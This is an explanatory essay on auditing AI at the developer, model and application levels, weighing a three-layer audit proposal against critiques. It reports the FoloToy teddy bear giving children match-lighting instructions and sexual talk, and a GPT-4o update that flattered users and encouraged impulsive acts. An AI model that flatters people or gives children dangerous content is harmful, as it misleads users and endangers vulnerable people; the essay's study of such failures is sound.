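# Auditing AI at three levels: the developer, the model and the application

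## What an AI audit is, and who builds an AI product

An AI audit is an independent examination of an AI system, or of the organisation responsible for it, that ends in a report to the people the result concerns. The idea comes from older practices such as financial audits and workplace safety inspections. Research on AI auditing began in earnest in 2014, when Christian Sandvig and colleagues published *Auditing Algorithms*. Most of the procedures that followed dealt with software that does one task, such as ranking job applicants. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, do many tasks, and often one company trains the model while others turn it into products.

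In response to that change, *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposed coordinated audits of the company that trains a model, of the model itself and of the products that use it. The paper defines auditing broadly, as a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence about an entity, weighing that evidence and reporting the result to those concerned. The entity can be software, a company, a procedure or a combination of these. A narrower tradition counts only tests of a system's outputs as audits, which would exclude the company.

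The hope that audits will make AI safer rests on three assumptions. The first is that regular and transparent procedures make for good governance, because a company has less room to pick the test that makes it look best if auditors follow known steps every time. The second is that early attention to risk prevents harm, because faults are easier to fix while the design can still change. The third is that an independent auditor, with no stake in the launch date, is more likely to report an unwelcome result than a colleague of the people who set the date. Mökander and colleagues conceded in 2023 that empirical research had yet to show how well any of the proposed ways of governing language models work.

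In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run consumed, and "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. An "assessment" involves either or both. The audits they want for the companies with the most capable models are a demanding kind of assessment, in which outsiders get deep access to information that the company does not publish. A consumer group that tests a product without such access has not done this kind of audit, but it may well have done an audit under the 2023 definition.

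### From developer to user

Kumma is a teddy bear that talks with children. The Singapore company FoloToy made it, but the bear's replies came from GPT-4o, a language model trained by OpenAI, according to OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025). OpenAI was the developer, FoloToy was the downstream developer, and the child was the user.

In November 2025 the US consumer group PIRG reported that the bear had explained how to find and light matches and, when researchers prompted it, had talked at length about sex. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reported that OpenAI then suspended FoloToy for breaking OpenAI's policies. FoloToy stopped selling the bear and began a safety review.

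It is hard to tell from the outside which company's work was at fault. OpenAI knew how it had trained GPT-4o, FoloToy knew what it had built around the model, and parents knew their own children. In AI products generally, each party can usually see and control only the components it manages, according to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026). *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that users understand best what they will use a system for, but may never hear of weaknesses that someone found further up the supply chain. A company's view of the chain tends to stop at the firms it has contracts with, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon" (summarised in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, 2026).

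Real chains also have more than three links. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) adds cloud companies that rent out computing power, data suppliers, and intermediaries that offer services such as monitoring or data labelling. Brundage and colleagues count any company that significantly extends what an existing model can do as a developer, so a downstream firm can become one by doing enough further training.

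### How a model becomes a talking bear

The developer starts with pre-training, feeding a neural network an enormous amount of text and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it can continue a passage well. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The result, called a base model, has learned a lot about language and the world. It would make a poor companion for a child, because it has learned to continue text of every sort and nobody has yet trained it to be helpful or careful.

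Post-training shapes how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for GPT-4o. OpenAI first trained the model on examples of ideal responses, some written by people and some by other models. It then had the model answer prompts, scored the answers on correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users liked them and similar criteria, and adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The choice and weighting of those scores matter a lot. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that, among other changes, gave weight to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ChatGPT users, and GPT-4o became markedly sycophantic, flattering people, endorsing their doubts and encouraging impulsive acts. OpenAI's early view was that several changes, each of which had looked good by itself, had combined to cause this. The model's name did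 not change, so an auditor's findings about "GPT-4o" from the month before would have described a version that ChatGPT users no longer had.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. Model developers do it as part of post-training, and downstream developers can do it too. A toymaker could fine-tune a model on several thousand gentle conversations with five-year-olds, as two firms described in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own legal data. In these arrangements, the downstream firm brings the data and expertise while the developer supplies the model and the computers, so both shape the result.

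The system prompt is a set of written instructions that the maker of a product places ahead of every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. For a toy bear, it might read: "You are a friendly toy. Use short words. Never discuss fire, knives or sex." It involves no training, and anyone who controls the product can rewrite it quickly. When OpenAI saw the effects of its April update, it changed ChatGPT's system prompt on Sunday night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about a day. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) treats system prompts as separate from the model because the model's creator intends other people to modify them. The same goes for the filters that many companies put around a model to block harmful text. A test of GPT-4o alone therefore leaves out much of what determines how a bear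 will talk.

### Kinds of audit

In a compliance audit, auditors compare an entity with a fixed standard. They might check, for example, whether a talking toy obeys the law on collecting children's data. A risk audit is open-ended, so auditors might ask what the toy could say that would get a child hurt. Mökander and colleagues thought compliance audits alone were unlikely to give adequate assurance for language models. Few settled standards existed in 2023, and a model used in many trades does not fit neatly under the rules of any one of them.

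Internal auditors work for the company and report to its board, while external auditors come from outside. A review team on OpenAI's payroll would be internal; the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from several companies, is external. Insiders see more, but they run a greater risk of colluding with the people they examine, and managers can ignore advice that threatens the business. Outsiders are less likely to collude but see less. Calling an internal audit "independent" is a stretch, but it is defensible because the auditors report directly to the board. External auditors may work with the company, which is called collaborative auditing, or without its help, which is called adversarial auditing and includes PIRG's toy tests.

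An audit can take place before or after a product's release. Before release, auditors can catch faults before they harm anyone. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems this way, which developers then fixed. After release, auditors can see what people actually do with the product, as PIRG did with Kumma. OpenAI's sycophantic update illustrates why checks before release may not be enough, although those checks were the company's own evaluations, not an audit. The automated tests and a small user trial gave good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, and two days of monitoring revealed the mistake.

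A one-off audit, or snapshot, describes a system on the day of the test. PIRG's annual toy report is a snapshot, and its 2026 edition covered seven chatbot toys. A system may change after such a test, as Pendley (2026) warned in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*: "The bear you buy in November may change by February." Brundage and colleagues think a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Under continuous auditing, software might sample a toy's replies every day and alert someone when they cross a set limit. This could also catch faults that a short session misses. In two of the toys from PIRG's 2026 test, the safety filters grew less reliable as conversations went on, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

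The remaining distinction is between process audits, which examine how an organisation works, and performance audits, which examine what a system does. Either might have caught the sycophancy problem. A process auditor could have noticed that OpenAI's release procedure had no specific test for sycophancy, a gap OpenAI later admitted. A performance auditor could have compared how often the new and old models flattered people.

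### How much an auditor can see

What auditors can find depends on what the company lets them see. People often call a system "black-box" if testers can only query it from outside and "white-box" if they can inspect its internals. Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards algorithm auditing*, replace these two categories with a scale of seven levels of access. In their notation, *f* is the model, *x* the input data that the developer used to train and check it, *y* the outcomes for those inputs, *θ* the model's adjustable parameters, and *L* the objective used in training.

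| Level | What the auditor can use | A check that becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Process access | Checklists and information about development; no contact with the model | Whether the company has risk controls |
| 2. Model access ("black-box") | *f*, with inputs of the auditor's own making | Attacks that try to provoke bad outputs |
| 3. Input access | *f*(*x*) | Whether groups receive different results |
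| 4. Outcome access ("grey-box") | *f*(*x*) and *y* | Whether the model errs more often for some groups |
| 5. Parameter control | *f*(*x*; *θ*) and *y* | Whether results stay stable when parameters shift |
| 6. Learning goal | *L*, along with everything at level 5 | Retraining the model and stress-testing it |
| 7. "White-box" | Everything, including the type and architecture of the model | How the developer chose and built the model |

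At each higher level, the auditor's findings are more detailed and accurate, but the company must reveal more. Existing laws require different levels. Koshiyama and colleagues interpret the European Union's Digital Services Act as requiring only level 1, because auditors assess the steps that online platforms take to reduce risk. They interpret New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, as requiring level 4.

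Mökander and colleagues use a coarser version with three steps. At the bottom, the auditor has only public information about how the developer built the system. In the middle, the auditor can work with the model itself, change its parameters and review its training objectives. At the top, which they call "white-box", the auditor sees everything the developer sees, including facilities, internal documents and staff. The term usually has a much narrower technical meaning, that a tester can inspect a model's weights and internal calculations. An auditor who has a copy of the weights but may not interview anyone has white-box access only in the technical sense. The two groups also disagree about who should have the top level of access. Koshiyama and colleagues consider it more suitable for internal auditors or in-house consultants because it exposes so much. Mökander and colleagues want outsiders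 to have it, which companies have obvious reasons to resist.

### Why audits of hiring tools do not carry over

The middle rungs of the ladder make most sense for a system whose answers someone can mark right or wrong. Hiring software comes close to this. Kazim, Koshiyama and colleagues (2021), in *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment*, show what an audit of such a tool involves. One of their measures is disparate impact, a ratio of selection rates:

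disparate impact = share of the disadvantaged group selected ÷ share of the advantaged group selected

If a tool passes 30 of every 100 women and 50 of every 100 men, the ratio of the pass rates is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 0.6, which gives the auditor a reason to look further. Another measure, equal opportunity difference, also needs outcome data. The auditor takes the candidates who deserved to pass according to a separate judgement, such as screening by hand, and compares the share of them that the tool passed in each group. Such checks can matter a great deal. Amazon, for example, retired a recruitment tool that had marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The checks work because a recruitment tool has one task, its decisions are easy to count, and anti-discrimination law already names the groups to compare.

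On the day its training ends, GPT-4o has no selection rate to audit, because it does not select anyone. Its developer cannot list all the ways other firms will use it, so it has no definite purpose that an auditor could judge to be lawful or unlawful. Nor can an auditor measure its effects on people until there are products that use it. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) notes that the range of possible outputs is close to limitless. Whether an output does harm also depends on where it appears. For example, instructions for lighting a match are useful in a camping app but dangerous in a teddy bear. Large models can also show abilities that their developers did not predict, and a checklist written for an earlier, narrower system would not cover them.

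An auditor could still run the hiring tests on a recruitment product that uses GPT-4o and detect a skewed ratio. But the auditor could not tell from the ratio whether the skew came from OpenAI's training or from the recruiter's system prompt, and a toymaker that uses the same model would learn almost nothing from it.

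## The argument for three coordinated audits

An auditor who could also test the model, and ask OpenAI how it chose its training data, would be more likely to find the source of the recruiter's skew. Mökander and colleagues base their proposal for three coordinated audits on this idea. A governance audit examines the developer's procedures, accountability structures and quality management. A model audit examines the trained model before anyone builds it into products. An application audit examines a product's purpose and its effects over time. The auditors at each level use the others' findings.

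### Where the proposal came from

None of the three audits was entirely new in 2023. IT auditors had long checked whether companies developed software in an orderly way and caught their own mistakes. Computer scientists had methods for testing and verifying models, and certifiers tested consumer goods for safety and legality before they went on sale. The proposal takes one layer from each tradition. It presents the model audit as its main addition, because governance and application audits already had well-established counterparts in software and systems engineering.

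Some people doubt that the certification tradition suits AI. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) criticizes many proposed policies for failing to confront the technical and strategic realities of creating powerful AI safely. This criticism applies less to the three-layer scheme than to certification alone, because two of the scheme's audits can begin before there is a product to certify.

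Mökander and colleagues call the design of audit procedures an art, not a science. They searched five databases for work on auditing AI, then followed citations to procedures written by companies, governments and industry associations, and ended up with 126 documents. They compared what the existing procedures could do with what makes language models hard to govern, and derived a list of claims about what a workable procedure must include. They then looked for the smallest set of audits that would satisfy every claim. They noted that some redundancy is useful in safety engineering, but that too much overlap blurs responsibilities and uses up scarce resources. They revised the draft after more than 20 interviews with researchers, professional auditors, policymakers and developers at leading AI companies. In his doctoral thesis, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023),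 which includes a version of the paper as a chapter, Mökander adds that he also compared the draft with two existing frameworks, one from the US standards institute NIST and one from ISACA, an association of IT auditors.

This is a sensible way to design a proposal, but it does not test whether the proposal works. The interviewees commented on a plan, and nobody carried out the three audits on a real developer, its model and a product and counted the problems the audits found.

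In 2024 Mökander and two new co-authors restated the scheme and extended it from language models to systems that generate images, audio and other content. Their chapter keeps the three layers and works most of the claims into running prose. It adds the concern that any fixed procedure will go out of date as systems become more autonomous and adaptable. The chapter aims to show how to audit generative AI well if policymakers and companies want to, not to prove that anyone should.

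### Seven claims about what audits need

The 2023 proposal rests on seven claims, which work as premises:

1. **Checking compliance is not enough.** Governance and model auditors therefore also look for open-ended risks. Application auditors check products against the law and against the model's known limits.
2. **Outsiders must do the auditing.** This applies to all three layers.
3. **Auditors and developers must work together.** This too applies to all three.
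4. **Auditors must examine both the organisation and the technology.** The governance audit covers the organisation, and the other two cover the technology.
5. **Technology audits need new methods**, because the old ones assume a system with one function in a known setting. The model layer bears most of this burden.
6. **Model audits have a key role in finding a model's limitations and telling others about them.** The model layer exists to do this.
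7. **Some auditing must continue after release.** Application auditors monitor products in use, and governance auditors check that the developer has planned for monitoring.

Some of these claims are much better supported than others. Claim 1 rests on the shortage of standards and the variety of trades that use one model. The first reason will weaken with time because governments and standards bodies can write more standards, so the second is more durable.

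Claim 3 is too strong. The proposal supports it with Michael Power's *The Audit Society*, a 1997 book about auditing in general, and one of the proposal's own examples counts against it. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial software for classifying gender in photographs made more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. They did this without help from the companies, which quickly improved their software once the results were out. PIRG also did not need FoloToy's help to find out what Kumma would say about matches. Governance auditors do need cooperation to read internal documents and interview staff, as do model auditors who want to inspect training data. But Mökander and colleagues themselves think application auditors can usually manage with access to the product and public information.

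Claim 3 is also in tension with claim 2. An auditor who helps a company shape its next model may later have to judge work that is partly their own. The authors acknowledge that people could reasonably doubt the independence of collaborative audits, whoever conducts them.

Claim 6, that model audits are important, is close to circular, because any scheme designed to satisfy it will include model audits. The argument for it is that a developer knows little about how other firms will use its model, so it should find out where the model fails and tell them. This holds when a toymaker in Singapore uses OpenAI's model. It holds less well when the developer also runs the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, because the developer can then see much of how people use the model.

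Claim 7 rightly calls for continued auditing, but one of its reasons is poor. According to Mökander and colleagues, a one-time audit cannot give meaningful assurance because language models show unexpected abilities and, in some cases, keep learning from new data. But a model with fixed weights does not learn from its conversations, as they say in a footnote, and companies normally run their chatbots on fixed weights. Better reasons for continued auditing are that developers replace models without changing their names (as OpenAI did in April 2025), product makers rewrite system prompts, and users think of new uses. However, replacing a model is a change at the model layer, and the scheme puts its continuous checks at the application layer. By the logic of claim 7, a developer that keeps updating a model needs repeated model audits too.

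### Which audit is meant to catch which risk

The 2023 proposal relies for its list of risks on *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind paper that sorts 21 risks into six areas. The table shows which layer the proposal assigns to each area.

| Risk area | Example | Layer said to address it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | A model works less well for some social groups | Application; model audits can expose causes in the training data |
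| Information hazards | A model leaks private details from its training data | Governance and model; application where a product infers sensitive facts about its users |
| Misinformation harms | Someone acts on false medical advice | Model |
| Malicious uses | A fraudster generates personalised scams | Governance |
| Human-computer interaction harms | A user trusts a human-like chatbot too much | Application |
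| Automation, access and environmental harms | Translators and copywriters lose their work | None for automation; application audits take in effects on the natural environment |

Some of the audits in the table are only fairly loosely connected to the risks they are said to address. Governance auditors are supposed to reduce malicious use by checking a developer's licence terms and access rules. Those checks will help against a fraudster who needs an account and fears losing it, but not much against one who has already downloaded a model's weights. Model auditors can measure how often a model makes false statements, but they cannot know who will believe those statements. The paper says that for most of the six areas governance audits help only indirectly, by clarifying a model's limits and intended purposes. It also describes its pairings as examples, so the table is a guide to where an auditor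 might start.

The list of risks also has gaps. Weidinger and colleagues began it in autumn 2020 and finished it in summer 2021. They left out most harms from training, such as poor working conditions for the people who label data, and risks that depend on a specific application. They also left out risks from abilities they expected to be several years away, and several years have now passed. An audit scheme could therefore match every row of the table and still miss many risks.

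The scheme is better in one respect than its gaps suggest. Kumma's advice about matches does not fit neatly into any row, because the information was neither private nor false, and nobody was using the bear to do harm. But an application auditor who asked what the product might do to its users would have good reason to check for such advice, even if it wasn't on a list from 2021.

Automation is the one harm that the paper explicitly leaves to others. It argues that if a capable model takes work from translators, that is not necessarily a failure of the technology, and that building less capable models would have drawbacks too. Its concerns are how fast the change comes and who benefits, which in its view social and political reform can address better than an audit of any particular system.

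### Whether three audits are necessary and sufficient

Mökander and colleagues claim that each audit is "individually necessary" and that the three are "jointly sufficient" to identify the risks of language models. In an appendix, they extend the claim of sufficiency to "the full range of risks". But they also say that their scheme does not capture every risk on Weidinger's list, which, taken literally, contradicts that claim.

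Distinguishing between identifying a risk and removing it helps only a little. An auditor could report that a copywriting tool will put copywriters out of work, even though no auditor can prevent it. But job losses build up across thousands of products, and an audit of one would reveal only a tiny part of the total.

The method behind the proposal has a similar gap. The authors looked for the smallest set of audits that satisfied their seven claims, so at best they showed that three layers are enough for that. None of the claims implies that every risk will show up in at least one audit, so a reader could accept all seven and still expect the audits to miss serious risks.

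Another objection comes from safety engineering. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, describe an older approach in which engineers assessed each component of a system and treated the sum of the assessments as an assessment of the whole. The approach came from industries that handled hazardous materials under tightly controlled conditions. It does not suit systems in which software and people interact freely, because the interaction can cause harm even when every part works as designed. One reply is that the three-layer proposal never called for three separate audits, since it says the audits give effective assurance only when coordinated. That is fair, but any claim that the audits are sufficient must then rest on the coordination, which is the least developed part of the scheme. The proposal also says that success depends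 on responsible people at each level who want good governance or have incentives to provide it.

The claim that all three audits are necessary is stronger. Only a governance auditor is likely to learn about weak safeguards around a developer's unreleased projects. Only an application auditor can judge whether a hiring product discriminates unlawfully, because the answer depends on the job and the jurisdiction. The model audit is harder to defend as strictly necessary, because auditors who examined enough products built on GPT-4o would probably find most of the model's important defects eventually. But the scheme does not require an audit of every product, and people can misuse a model directly without building a product. A model audit also finds a shared defect once, before hundreds of firms have built products on the model.

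The argument requires someone to ask about the developer, the model and the application, but it does not require exactly three audits. Mökander and colleagues say that the boundaries between the audits overlap and could be drawn differently. For example, reviewing training data is part of both the governance audit, which checks the company's procedures, and the model audit, which looks for sources of bias.

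A more modest version of the two claims survives these objections. If auditors skip the company, the model or the products, nobody will be looking for some important risks. If they examine all three and share what they find, somebody will be responsible for looking for most risks that come from a developer's conduct, a model's behaviour or a product's use of the model, though they may still fail to find them. The paper comes close to this version when it says that three layers cover a sufficiently large part of development and deployment while remaining practical.

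### Why the scheme stops at three

An auditor might also want to know what procedures FoloToy had, if any, who decided that Kumma was ready for children, and what tests that person had seen. The scheme, however, provides governance audits only for companies that develop models. Mökander and colleagues considered extending them to downstream developers but decided against it, reasoning that so many scattered firms build on language models that the audits would be difficult to implement.

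This reason appears to rule out application audits too, though the scheme includes them. Every downstream developer has at least one product, so there are at least as many products as firms. If there are too many firms for governance audits, there are also too many products for application audits.

The paper partly answers this by proposing that governance and model audits be obligatory and application audits selective. Mökander suggests in his thesis that auditors could limit application audits to high-risk uses. But the same limit would work for governance audits. A regulator could require them of firms that use language models in toys or medical products, but not of a firm that uses one in a recipe app.

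A better defence is that application audits can cost less than governance audits, although the paper does not put it in these terms. A governance auditor needs documents, staff interviews and confidentiality agreements, while an application auditor can often work with the product and its published instructions. Some of the monitoring can also run automatically. In fields like medical devices, regulators already test products and could add an application audit. It might therefore be feasible to carry out a thousand application audits, even though that many governance audits would not be.

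The proposal already includes some governance auditing of downstream developers. Under the proposal, application auditors would check whether a firm followed good practice in its tests before release, and whether it has a plan for monitoring and procedures for handling failures. These checks all concern how the firm works. Some downstream firms also already count as developers under Brundage and colleagues' broader definition. The large number of downstream firms is a good reason to be selective about which ones to audit and to keep most of those audits light, but not to exempt all of them from a full governance audit.

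The number of developers could one day become a problem for the top layer too. According to the paper, governance audits of developers make sense only while few organisations have the resources to train and release large models.

### The case for auditing only applications

Others would audit fewer layers. If harm depends on where and how people use a model, perhaps auditors should examine only its uses. The best support for this objection is *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in March 2024.

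The main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a project deadline is close and ask the recipient to click on a link. Nothing in that text is malicious, because the harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. To stop its model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing similar emails for anyone, including honest marketers. Disinformation raises the same problem. Someone can ask a model for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards. The essay cites research which found that true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false material did.

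The argument against model audits is that the harm an output does depends on facts outside the model. A model auditor doesn't have those facts, because the audit happens before the model's uses are known. The auditor therefore cannot judge whether the model is safe, and a report that appears to contain such a judgment may mislead the firms that rely on it. On this view, the money would be better spent on auditing products, where the facts are available.

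Narayanan and Kapoor do not go that far. Their essay is mostly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to problems such as bias and accidents. They accept that some outputs are bad in any context, such as sexual images of children or long passages of memorised copyrighted text. They also think it makes sense to study models to understand the harm from flawed legal or medical advice. And they want outsiders to keep attacking models in tests, a practice called red teaming. Since any model can be misused, the purpose of these tests would be to warn society about what attackers will soon be able to do.

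Their reasoning is also a problem for application audits. If the phisher uses an ordinary email assistant, neither the assistant's auditor nor the underlying model's auditor can see the harmful web page. The defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as email scanners and lists of blocked addresses, are further downstream, with the people criminals target. They also want companies that host models to monitor and report on misuse, and a governance auditor would be well placed to check this.

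Mökander and colleagues answered a general form of the objection in 2023, before the essay appeared, and the 2024 chapter repeats the answer almost unchanged. They call the choice between auditing applications and auditing further upstream a false dichotomy. Some risks can only be dealt with in applications, but others, such as those from badly sourced training data, are easier to deal with earlier. A developer does not control everything that determines whether its model causes harm, but it should take proportionate precautions against foreseeable risks at the stages it does control. Responding to the essay itself, Cullen (2024) argued similarly in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

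This reply is persuasive as far as it goes, but the authors conclude from it that application audits need governance audits beside them. It does not by itself justify a model audit. Their more modest account of what model audits are for is a better argument for that. In their view, a model audit cannot establish that a model is ethical in any general sense, but it can make claims about the model's abilities and limits more precise, which helps other firms design their products. For example, a toymaker benefits from knowing that a model's safeguards weaken in long conversations, even if nobody can say whether the model is "safe" in the abstract. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not count against a model audit of this kind, though it is a good reason to distrust one that ends in a certificate of safety.

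### Two similar-sounding schemes

Two other well-known schemes also have three parts, and each shares an author with work discussed above. Weidinger and her colleagues' 2023 paper describes three layers of evaluation, which differ in what the evaluator examines. For misinformation, an evaluator at the capability layer measures how often a system produces falsehoods. At the human interaction layer, the evaluator studies whether users are deceived, which may depend on who they are and on whether the product labels its output clearly. At the systemic impact layer, the evaluator studies the effects on public knowledge and on trust in the media. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) describes this last layer as including effects that emerge only at scale, such as political polarisation.

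The capability layer resembles the model audit, but it also includes filters and other parts around the model. The human interaction layer is closest to the application audit. None of the evaluation layers covers the developer as an organisation, though Weidinger and colleagues note that evaluation can form part of a wider audit that does. The three audits do not properly cover effects that arise from many products together, which the systemic layer was designed to study.

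The "three lines of defence" divide responsibility for risk within one organisation and are distinct from the three audits. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, described how AI companies could use them, a year before he co-wrote the proposal for three audits. The first line consists of the researchers and managers who build the products and handle the risks that come with them. The second line, which might include a risk or compliance team, gives them expert support but also monitors and challenges them. The third line consists of internal auditors, who check the work of the other two.

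The three lines model is popular in other industries. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, 75 per cent of those familiar with the model said that their organisation followed it. In 2022, Schuett found no sign that the big technology companies or the leading AI laboratories had adopted it, although the big technology companies had internal auditors. He also found no high-quality studies of whether the model reduces risk, though there was some evidence that internal audit alone does. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, for instance, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. Critics say that several layers of oversight can create a false sense of security, and that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. Both criticisms could also apply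 to three coordinated audits.

All three lines are part of the company that a governance auditor examines. If OpenAI adopted them, its internal auditors would be the third line, and an external governance auditor would want to know whether they could really challenge the people building the models. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) also treats whether the three lines work in practice as something to audit, by an external auditor if necessary.

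## Governance audits: examining the developer's organisation

A governance auditor assesses whether a company is likely to notice problems with its models and deal with them. This includes checking that internal auditors can challenge the people who build the models. Mökander and colleagues cite research that found that a company's procedures and incentives influence the technology it makes, and that measures against risk work best when companies apply them openly and consistently, with support from senior management. They say an auditor should, at a minimum, review the company's governance structures, create an audit trail of the model's development, and map who is responsible for what.

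They describe these tasks in general terms and set no pass mark. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) gives more detailed guidance on evidence. It covers a narrower check, but most of the documents, interviews and tests it lists would be just as useful in a full governance audit.

### Reviewing governance structures

The auditor checks whether the company follows good practice when it develops models, and whether its quality management would detect the risks specific to language models. Organisation charts, board minutes and the written release procedure show what is supposed to happen. To find out whether it does, the auditor could trace a recent release from the first test results to the final approval, reading the emails and interviewing the people involved.

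A release procedure can fail because staff skip it when a launch date is close. It can also fail when everyone follows it, if it has no step for a risk the company knows about. Mökander and colleagues think a company's own quality managers may miss such flaws through confirmation bias, which is their main reason for bringing in outsiders.

They also advise auditors to keep accountability separate from blame at this stage, because an engineer who expects punishment for skipping a test is unlikely to mention it. Homewood and colleagues add that employees may doubt that speaking up will change anything, worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement, or stand to gain if the model launches and the company's value rises. Private interviews, anonymous surveys and protection for whistleblowers can help, but an auditor should assume that some staff are still withholding information.

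### Creating an audit trail

An audit trail is a dated record of how a company developed a model. It covers the model's intended purpose, the design choices, the training data and the tests. Companies already record some of this in standard documents. A datasheet describes a training dataset, a model card describes a model's intended uses and performance, and a system card typically reports the safety testing of a whole system. The auditor would also want internal records, such as experiment reports, approval emails and logs of which version users had on which day.

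Regulators can use the audit trail to check whether a system meets local law, and the developer can use it to decide which uses its licences should forbid. Mökander and colleagues also expect staff to make better decisions when they have to justify their choices in writing, because this makes the trade-offs explicit. An auditor who arrives after training can only collect and check what people recorded at the time, although Mökander and colleagues call the task "creating" an audit trail.

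An auditor can test a company's paper trail by choosing a single decision, such as a change to the scores used in post-training, and asking who proposed it, what evidence they had and who approved it. If nobody can find out, or if the only record is an explanation written after a complaint, the company fails the test even if the decision was a good one, because no outsider can check it.

### Mapping roles and responsibilities

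The auditor also needs to know who is accountable for each risk. Job descriptions and signed statements from managers help, but interviews are likely to reveal more. An auditor could ask five people separately who has the power to stop a release. The developer fails this check if all five give different answers, or if they all name someone who sees the test results only after the launch.

Mökander and colleagues use Buolamwini and Gebru's study of gender classifiers to argue for this task. They reason that the companies fixed their software so quickly after publication that the main problem must have been poor risk management. The quick fix suggests that the companies could have acted earlier, but it is weaker evidence that a clear list of responsibilities would have made them look for the problem.

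### What the auditor needs to see

These tasks require white-box access in the broad sense, which covers the company as well as the model. Mökander and colleagues point out that IT auditors already get this kind of access to operational records. They consider it especially important for AI safety because governance auditors should also examine the safeguards around high-risk projects that a company would rather not discuss in public. The company and the auditor would first have to sign agreements on confidentiality and data sharing.

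Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four kinds:

| Kind of source | Examples | What a reviewer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, public statements | How the company intends to govern itself |
| Procedural | Process documents, internal reports, approval emails | Whether the processes exist |
| Operational | Staff interviews, meetings, walkthroughs of a task | Whether people follow the processes |
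| Technical | Evaluation results, system logs, the reviewer's own tests | Whether the safeguards work on real systems |

A reviewer who stops at the top row will learn little, because a company can write an excellent policy and ignore it. The lower rows give more confidence but also expose more secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. They suggest precautions used in other sensitive industries, such as supervised reading rooms, a log of every file a reviewer opens, and separate permissions for each team member. Security concerns don't justify refusing all access, since a reviewer can interview staff about a release without being able to copy the model's weights.

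### Who reads the report

The main readers of a governance audit are the developer's managers and directors, who should get a full and frank account of the weaknesses. The auditor may recommend changes, but the company is responsible for making them. Regulators are another audience, because a developer may need to show them that it has a legally required risk management system. Downstream developers need to know the model's intended purpose, its limits and how the developer tested it.

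Mökander and colleagues expect the full report to stay private, as governance audit reports usually do. A report that only the board reads undermines their argument that governance audits improve accountability because publishing the results stops companies from covering up bad outcomes.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of security weaknesses would help attackers. But the same report might contain things a toymaker needs to know, for example that the developer often changes a model without telling its customers. If the developer chooses what to pass on, it can use security as an excuse for withholding facts that are merely embarrassing. In 2023 Mökander and colleagues wrote that some of the evidence could be "curated" for regulators and downstream firms, without saying who would do this. Their 2024 chapter gives auditors the job of writing separate reports for these readers. This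 is an improvement, because an auditor has less reason than the developer to leave out bad news.

### What an ISO certificate shows

AI companies can already pay for a certification process that resembles part of a governance audit. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation develops, provides or uses AI. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that Schellman, an accredited certification firm, had certified its system (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic called this independent validation of its framework for identifying and reducing risks. OpenAI reports in *Security & privacy* that it also maintains a management system under the standard, and that this system covers its consumer and business products and models.

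A certificate shows that a certifier examined the company's management system and judged that it met the standard. It is useful evidence that the company has policies, assigned roles and a process for assessing risk, but not that any particular model is safe, accurate or honest. A company can follow a sound process and still produce a bad model, and it can replace a model while keeping the certificate.

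According to ISO (2025), a company that wants to put a mark of conformity on an AI product needs a separate product certification scheme. However, assessors in that scheme can reuse the company's management certificate to avoid repeating work.

Buyers should also check how much of the company a certificate covers. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* notes that the certified "organisation" can be a single department of a larger one. Microsoft announced certification for Azure AI Foundry Models and Microsoft Security Copilot, two of its many AI products. Even for these two, the certificate covers only how Microsoft manages them.

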